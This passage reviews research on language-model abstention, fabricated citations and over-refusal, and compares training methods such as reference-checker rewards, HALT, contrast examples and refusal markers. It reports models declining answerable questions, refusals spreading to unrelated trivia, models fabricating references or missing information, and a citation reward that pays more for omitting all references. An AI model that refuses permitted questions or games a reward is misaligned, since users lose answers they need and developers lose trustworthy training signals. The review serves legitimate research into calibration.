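Carbon's caution doesn't by itself amount to over-refusal. If Carbon could match Fable 5.1's 68%, the highest share of right answers in the October results, by answering everything, it would get about 9 more questions right out of every 37 it had left unanswered or answered only partially. That is about one in four, well below the threshold of one in two, so under the benchmark's scoring it was right not to answer these questions fully, taken as a group. It may still be able to get some of them right most of the time, as with the high-confidence group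 in the invented example of 1,000 questions.

MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in September, at 1%. Its scores were far below the highest, and it probably achieved that rate by declining to answer nearly every time it didn't know.

### Which tests separate out the numbers

AA-Omniscience includes numbers and dates among its answers, but Artificial Analysis reports results by field and programming language, not by type of answer. The benchmark also can't be used to compare numbers with references, because Jackson and colleagues excluded most questions about publishing details. They have released a tenth of the questions. A tester could pick out the numeric ones and make a model answer those it refused, but the sample would be small, and Jackson and colleagues already warn against using the released questions to compare single fields.

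SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, could be used to measure how often a model declines to give a number. According to *SimpleQA Failure Analysis*, SimpleQA labels every question by the type of answer, with separate labels for numbers and dates, so anyone with a model's graded responses could calculate the rate. The analysis also quotes the system card OpenAI published with GPT-5, which reports that the model answered 55% of the questions correctly with reasoning and 46% without. These figures don't show how many of the remaining questions GPT-5 got wrong and how many it declined to answer.

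Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, does separate the two. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises the card as reporting that the model answered 60.1% of the questions in 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult factual questions, correctly and was unsure on 12.9%. The other 27% of its answers were wrong, so it gave a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right, much like Fable 5.1 on AA-Omniscience. The summary classes both wrong citations and wrong dates as "factual hallucinations". If a developer penalised everything in that category equally during training, the model would have little reason to treat an approximate date differently from an invented reference.

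### Models that answer questions with no answer

Guessing is easier to detect when a question has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some lack necessary information. For example, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, have no known answer or concern events after the model's training.

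In a test of 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, larger models abstained hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Their reasoning often included doubts that were missing from their final answers.

Four of the datasets contain mathematics or science problems with information removed, mostly with numeric answers. Letting one model reason for longer improved its accuracy on the complete problems, but it abstained on the incomplete ones only as often as before or less. In one case it invented the missing information. These results are separate from the rest of the benchmark, but they concern numbers that nobody could work out, not ones a model could estimate.

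Kirichenko and colleagues also checked whether models decline answerable questions. They found that abstention precision, the share of abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, was generally high. This is some evidence against widespread over-refusal, at least in models from 2024 and early 2025. But precision can be high even when a model declines many answerable questions. If a model declines 450 of 900 unanswerable questions and 40 of 100 answerable ones, its precision is 92%, although it refuses 40% of the questions it should answer.

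Later tests also found many guesses. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) gave two models medical questions for which "I don't know or cannot answer" was sometimes the right option, but did not warn them of this. When that option was right, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol chose it only 8.6% of the time with reasoning and 4.3% without. It answered 94.6% of the answerable questions correctly. An older model, GPT-4o, chose the option 3.7% of the time with an ordinary prompt and about half the time with prompts that warned of unanswerable questions. A low abstention rate may therefore partly reflect the lack of a warning in the prompt.

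*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses a design that can detect both false abstention and false commitment. Each question appears twice, once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong option in its place. Declining to answer the first version is a false abstention, and choosing an answer in the second is a false commitment. Researchers using this design don't have to judge which questions are answerable in principle, but it tests only multiple-choice answers, so a model can't give its own estimate.

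### Recognising a problem without mentioning it

A model may guess because it doesn't notice a problem, or because it notices and answers anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, conclude that reasoning models can recognise flawed questions but often don't abstain. They monitored models' reasoning and intervened while the models answered, which made them abstain more often and preserved their performance on ordinary problems.

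Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested the same idea on ambiguous questions. "What is the population of Lyon?" would be one, since it doesn't specify a year or whether to count the suburbs. They gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. The models answered the questions in one test and judged whether each was ambiguous in another.

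When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. They still almost always answered these questions when asked to. Without extra documents to consult, no model refused more than 1.7% of the ambiguous questions or asked for clarification on more than 4.9%.

The models were worse at detecting ambiguity than this suggests, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions and 62% of the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B flagged 70% and 68%, so it barely distinguished between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the widest gap, flagging 55% of the ambiguous questions and 30% of the clear ones. A model that raised every ambiguity it flagged would interrupt users constantly, often for no reason.

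GPT-4.1 answered 69% of the study's 425 clear questions correctly. It never refused, so nearly a third of its answers were wrong, or at least didn't match the reference. Any training OpenAI had given it against fabrication hadn't made it reluctant to answer trivia.

Telling a model to look for problems in questions can make it dispute sound ones. *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), an explainer on recent research, describes a small trial from Wagner's *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026). Llama-3.1-8B, instructed to check the premises of questions, disputed 74% of the false ones and also 57% of questions that had nothing wrong with them. This result came from instructing one small model, not from training it, but it shows caution spreading to questions that didn't need it.

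The same explainer reports a milder effect in larger models. When Handler, Bedi and Shah removed the correct option from medical exam questions, five leading models still chose an answer 55% to 81% of the time on one set. Prompts that stressed safety reduced the average from roughly 70% to 48%. Those figures don't measure how often the same prompts made the models decline ordinary questions.

### Measured cases of withheld answers

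Some released models withhold numbers when asked for estimates. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did so in Hobor and colleagues' test. Gemini's median error was higher when it answered every question, so the questions it had skipped were probably harder. But that error was 21%, which is still low enough for many purposes, so some of the skipped estimates may have been useful.

The evidence of over-refusal is stronger for factual questions in general. When offered the option to refuse, the larger Qwen model in Che and colleagues' study declined about half the questions it could answer, even before further training. Gemma gave more right answers after Ellinger and Groh trained it to be less precise when unsure, so the released version had probably been declining some questions it could have answered approximately. Many of its other abstentions, however, had avoided errors.

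Such counts depend on how testers grade a hedged figure, such as "I don't know the exact figure, but it could have been about 450,000." Jackson and colleagues instruct graders to count this as an abstention. In one of their examples, a model responds that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, then names two candidates, one of them correct, and the grader must mark the response "not attempted". Kirichenko and colleagues would probably count the Lyon response as an abstention too, since their definition includes uncertainty and caveats. Su and Cardie would count it as both a refusal and an answer. Ellinger and Groh score a response directly whenever their software can extract a date or place from it, so a hedged date would count as an answer. Some of the abstentions in published results may therefore contain an estimate.

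### Why a high abstention rate has no clear cause

Carbon abstains far more often than Fable 5.1, but nobody outside the companies can trace the difference to training against fabricated citations, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their full training mixtures. Google may have rewarded abstention on all factual questions, used more examples of "I don't know" answers, or trained Carbon to do well on benchmarks that penalise errors. Any of these could produce a high abstention rate without training examples about references.

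Some of the difference may have causes other than training on uncertainty. AA-Omniscience counts every refusal as "not attempted", so it doesn't separate refusals of medical questions that seem dangerous from refusals due to uncertainty. Artificial Analysis also lists the Claude models with a "default fallback", which suggests that a second model answers some of the questions. The benchmark's prompt also encourages abstention, while ordinary users rarely tell an assistant that they would prefer no answer to a wrong one.

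Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of Tülu 3, whose developers released the training data and the model from each stage of post-training. This allowed the researchers to identify the stage at which the model's behaviour changed. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly increased abstention, but fine-tuning sharply reduced it on questions that lacked necessary context. This may be because the training data contained few such questions, though the researchers could only suggest this explanation. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions with checkable results then reduced abstention overall.

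## Training against fabricated citations while keeping numeric estimates

Outsiders can't tell which part of a model's training made it cautious, but the developer chooses the rewards and training examples. The narrowest intervention is to penalise invented references, which a program can detect by looking up whether the cited article exists. The developer can do this without penalising everything else the model is unsure of.

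### Rewarding references that exist

Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford student project, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model answers medical questions from memory and lists its references. A checker, adapted from the one that Abbonato (2026) presents in *CheckIfExist*, then searches two scholarly databases for each reference and accepts it if the details match a record closely enough. If V of the N references pass and I fail, the reward is

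R = (V − 2I)/N − 0.1 · k/S,

where k of the S sentences in the answer have no citation. An answer without any references gets −1.

This formula does not depend on whether the numbers in the answer are right. In a ten-sentence answer, giving an estimate in a sentence without a citation lowers the score by 0.01 points, so the model has almost no incentive to withhold it.

Before training, 85.5% of the model's references on 40 test questions failed the check. Goyal trained it with GRPO on 1,479 questions about Covid-19. The failure rate fell to 76.7% after 750 steps, then rose to 79.7% by the end of training. The 76.7% figure is probably slightly too low, because Goyal picked that checkpoint by its results on the same 40 questions. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a lower failure rate, 68.5%, without this training.

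The model cited slightly more after training, giving 7.7 references per answer compared with 7.2 before. Together with the failure rates, this means the number of invented references per answer hardly changed. It was 6.2 at the start, 5.9 at the best checkpoint and 6.2 at the end. The model mostly added real references rather than replacing invented ones.

Some of the improvement may also come from leaving out details. The share of references with a DOI, the identifier that publishers assign to an article, fell from 54% to 14%. The checker apparently rejects a reference to a real article if the DOI belongs to a different one, so a reference that would fail with the wrong DOI can pass without one.

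Goyal set the reward for an answer without references at −1 to stop the model from omitting them to avoid the penalty, but −1 is too mild for that. If every sentence has a citation and a share x of the references is real, the reward is 3x − 2, which is above −1 only when x is more than a third. Even at its best checkpoint the model averaged −1.31, so it would have earned more by giving no references. It may not have learned to do this because it rarely or never wrote such an answer during training, which left GRPO nothing to reinforce. A different model might learn to omit all references, including real ones, but the reward would still give it little reason to withhold estimates.

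Whether the training affected numeric questions is unknown. Goyal filtered the training data to remove questions that ask for a single statistic or a date, and did not measure refusals on them. The model used cautious phrases such as "may" and "suggests" about as often after training as before, which is weak evidence against a general rise in caution.

Rewarding a model only for citing sources that exist can also make its references less relevant. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the original model cited a study on that subject, while the trained one cited better-known papers on anxiety and epilepsy. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses a reward that also scores whether the cited source supports the claim. But a claim without a citation gets no credit for support if a judge decides that it needs one. An answer of "about 450,000" without a source would probably lose points. To keep estimates,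 a developer could exempt figures that the model presents as its own estimates.

The checker's mistakes also matter, because the model learns from them. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) assessed five checking tools, including CheckIfExist, and found that all of them were limited by errors in extracting references, incomplete records and gaps in the databases. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the machine-learning conference ICLR reported a significant rate of false alarms when it screened its 2026 submissions automatically. Naboulsi found that database searches alone agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, and added a language model with web access to review the failures. Goyal's checker did better on a small set of 47 references, accepting no invented ones and rejecting about 8% of the real ones.

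A checker that often rejects real but obscure works would teach the model to cite only famous ones. The penalty could also be smaller for citing a real paper with wrong details than for inventing one. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes these two failures.

### Looking references up

A model that can search doesn't have to recall references from memory. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to find the missing citation in a scientific passage. The model searches an index of papers and must choose one it has found, so it can't name a paper that doesn't exist. It earns 1 point for choosing the paper originally cited and 0 otherwise. Training raised its success rate on 299 new passages from 49.4% to 59.8%.

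The remaining errors are real papers that the author did not cite, though some may support the claim just as well. Choi and colleagues kept only passages whose source a search could find, and declining earned no reward, so the model got no practice saying that no source fits. If asked to support a false claim, it might return a real but irrelevant paper.

Developers can also add a link check, which requires no training. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three commercial models a tool that tests whether a web link works, and let them correct their answers. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This approach doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't teach the model to refuse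 numeric questions.

The models may have improved partly by citing less. GPT-5.1 gave 11 links per question with the tool, compared with 46 in the researchers' larger test without it, although the two tests differed in other ways. A working link also doesn't show that the page supports the claim. The model also has to use the tool sensibly. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds.

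*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model with access to a database can still corrupt a reference's details while processing search results. A developer can avoid this by having the model return only the record's identifier and letting a program print the reference.

### Dropping the source and keeping the estimate

When a model has to answer from memory, its developer can train it to leave out only the part it is unsure of. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, by Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), describes four steps for preparing training responses that teach this.

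1. The base model writes a response to each question.
2. A program splits the response into fragments, which are single facts in a biography and single steps in a solution to a mathematics problem.
3. A larger model compares the fragments with a reference text or solution.
4. In a biography, the developer deletes the wrong facts and keeps the rest. In a solution, "Unsure from here" replaces the first wrong step and everything after it.

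The developer then fine-tunes the base model on the edited responses. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained Llama3-70B this way on a mixture of biographies, mathematics, medicine and programming. On average, 87% of the fragments the model wrote were correct, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. But its responses contained only 25% of the correct fragments a full answer needs, about half as many as after ordinary fine-tuning. These results are for the most cautious setting they report. The developer can choose a less cautious setting, but must train a separate model for each one.

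Suppose the base model writes, "Lyon had about 450,000 inhabitants in 1901, according to Dupont (1987)", and the citation is made up. The edited response should be "Lyon had about 450,000 inhabitants in 1901. I can't name a source for this figure." Ordinary refusal training would replace the whole answer, including the estimate.

The estimate survives only if the developer handles three details correctly:

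- **Splitting.** "Dupont gives the population as 450,000" is a single false statement, and deleting it deletes the number. The program has to separate the population from the claim about who reported it.
- **Order.** If the developer treats the answer as a chain of steps and the source comes first, "Unsure from here" replaces the number too.
- **Tolerance.** The judge has to accept near misses, or it will mark 450,000 as wrong.

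Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested a version that marks doubtful fragments as uncertain instead of removing them. Responses stayed about as complete as with ordinary fine-tuning, and most of the errors fell in the marked parts. A developer could mark doubtful numbers, since the reader still gets a usable estimate, but delete doubtful references, since the reader may copy an invented one even when it is marked.

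The mathematics set, whose problems have exact solutions, was the closest to a numeric test. The biographies probably contained many dates, but there are no separate results for the dates.

Naboulsi's experiments suggest that models can drop references without refusing to answer. When a line was added to the prompt saying that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation, the share of answers containing a citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%, and the models almost never declined to answer. Naboulsi did not check whether the answers without citations were useful.

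### Contrast examples for citations and numbers

Besides editing responses, developers have to choose which questions to train on. In the toy rule, the model gave uncertain numbers and known citations only when the training data included contrast examples of both. A complete set covers numbers and citations, each with cases where the model knows the answer and cases where it doesn't.

| Type | Question | Response to train on |
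| --- | --- | --- |
| Known citation | Which article first described the double helix of DNA? | Watson and Crick, "Molecular Structure of Nucleic Acids", *Nature*, 1953. |
| Unsure citation | Which journal article covers Lyon's growth around 1900? | I can't name one with confidence. A library catalogue should list work on the city's history. |
| Known number | How many people lived in Lyon in 2023? | 519,127. |
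| Unsure number | How many people lived in Lyon in 1901? | About 450,000, and probably between 400,000 and 520,000. The census has the exact count. |

As in the standard recipe, the developer sorts the questions by sampling the model's own answers. A number the model is unsure of belongs in the table if the samples miss the exact figure but mostly land within the tolerance. The developer can set the width of the range from the spread of the samples, since a range taken from the true answer would teach the model to claim more precision than it has. Numbers that are useless unless exact, such as half-remembered phone numbers, need separate examples in which the model abstains.

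The citation half can follow the design of Naboulsi's 900 questions. A third concern well-known works, a third concern obscure works, and a third have no correct citation. To make sure the last group had none, Naboulsi searched four databases for similar titles and discarded any question that too closely resembled a real work.

Unlike CRaFT's filtering, contrast examples also show the model what an estimate looks like.

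*Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that adding similar but answerable questions limits the spread of refusals. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on a general set of instructions mixed with 2,000 refusals of questions about time, mostly about events after the model's training data ended. Refusals on TriviaQA rose from about 0% to 15%, although its questions were unrelated. Even 200 refusals had a noticeable effect. When the researchers added one answerable question about a dated event for each refusal, refusals on TriviaQA did not rise.

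The protection was weaker with fewer contrast examples. A second experiment covered a broader range of refusals and used only one contrast example for every ten refusals. The model refused 18% of the questions it should have answered, compared with 32% without contrast examples and 1% without any refusal training. Jain and colleagues didn't check whether the model would have answered the refused questions correctly.

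In the first experiment, adding questions about dated events protected trivia in general, but adding known citations alone may not protect numbers in the same way. The toy rule predicts that it won't. The model can often tell from the date in a question whether to refuse, but the wording of a request for a reference doesn't show whether the model remembers one. The model may therefore have to rely on its own uncertainty, and it is also uncertain about many numbers. It is safer to include questions about uncertain numbers in the training data too.

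### Hard questions that the model should still answer

If all the answered examples are easy, the model may still learn to refuse anything difficult. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, faced this problem in a system that searches for documents and then answers from them. The answering part gets 1 point for a correct answer when the documents contain it, and 1 point for abstaining when they don't. To discourage needless abstention, Park and colleagues added irrelevant documents to some of the answerable examples, which made the answer harder to find.

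The paper explains the effect with a simple model. Each question has a difficulty h between 0 and 1, and the system answers if h is at most a cut-off θ. If no answerable training question is harder than some level b, raising θ above b brings no additional reward and only makes the system answer more questions whose documents lack the answer.

Suppose a higher cut-off would make the system answer 20 such questions and lose 20 points. If the training data also contain 50 hard answerable questions that it would get right 60% of the time, it gains 30 points on those, and the higher cut-off scores better overall. With only 20 of these answerable questions, it gains 12 points, and the lower cut-off remains better.

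When Park and colleagues left out the harder examples, the system more often abstained during training on questions it should have answered. Its average accuracy on seven sets of questions fell from 47.2% to 44.6%. They had switched off abstention for these tests, so refusals did not cause the drop. The system had also become worse at answering from messy evidence.

For numeric questions, the equivalent would be estimates that are difficult but worth giving, such as the populations of small towns. Without them, the set of four types above would fill up with large cities, and the model might learn to estimate only those. Finding suitable questions takes more work than adding documents. Park and colleagues could label an example as answerable by checking whether the documents contained the answer. When a model answers from memory, the developer has to run each question several times and keep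 those where the share of close enough answers exceeds the answer threshold. Nobody has tested this with numeric estimates.

### Making abstention adjustable

Even well-chosen examples set a single level of caution, which will be wrong for some users. Jain and colleagues designed their method mainly to solve this problem. They begin every training response with a marker that indicates whether a refusal or an answer follows. The trained model predicts the marker first, and the application makes the model refuse only if the probability of the refusal marker exceeds a threshold, which the developer can change without retraining.

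They also trained a model with a separate marker for each of five categories of refusal. When they made it more cautious in two categories, refusals in those categories rose from 85% to 90% and from 86% to 94%, while wrongful refusals stayed at about 12%. With a single marker for all refusals, a similar change raised wrongful refusals from 13% to 23%.

A developer could use one marker for "no reliable reference" and another for "no usable estimate". An application for historians might then strictly refuse doubtful references but almost always allow an estimate. If a user asks for both a population and its source, the response would need two parts, because a single marker at the start would apply to both.

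The markers have other limits. One of Jain and colleagues' categories overlapped with the others, and suppressing its marker had little effect because the model refused under a different one. In the experiment on questions about time, wrongful refusals did not fall below about 35% at any threshold. The researchers attribute this to refusals in the general instructions, which the markers could not switch off. A marker also predicts whether the training data would call for a refusal, not how likely an estimate is to be close enough, so the developer would have to set the threshold using numeric questions with known answers.

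With more recent methods, such as Che and colleagues' confidence reports and TAPS, an estimate already exists when the developer lowers the threshold. A model trained with refusal markers must instead produce one after learning to refuse, and Jain and colleagues did not test how good such answers are.

### Cost, control and evidence

None of these studies reports results for numbers that a model can only estimate.

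| Method | Main cost | What the developer can adjust | Closest test on numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward from a reference checker | Reinforcement learning and database searches | Points for real, invented and missing references | None; Goyal removed single-statistic questions from training |
| Looking references up | Searches for every answer | Which sources to search and when to reject a link | None |
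| HALT | Sampling, a judge with reference answers, and fine-tuning | Caution, with a new model for each level | Mathematics problems with exact solutions |
| Contrast examples | Writing and sorting questions, then fine-tuning | The mix of examples, before training | Trivia, without separate results for numbers |
| Hard answerable examples | Extra examples during reinforcement learning | How many to add and how hard to make them | Questions answered from documents, without separate results for numbers |
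| Refusal markers | Labelling refusals by category, then fine-tuning | A threshold for each category, after training | None |

Looking references up works best against invented references and carries the least risk for numeric estimates, at least when it leaves the weights unchanged. It is the obvious first choice for an assistant that can search. Goyal's reward also barely affects numeric estimates, but the model still invented more than three-quarters of its references, so a developer would need another method as well.

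For a model that must answer from memory, the evidence for contrast examples is the most relevant, because Jain and colleagues measured refusals on questions outside the training topic. Contrast examples are also easy to combine with HALT, since both change only the fine-tuning data. HALT can supply answers that keep the number and drop the source, and the contrast examples can show the model when to give a reference, an estimate or neither.
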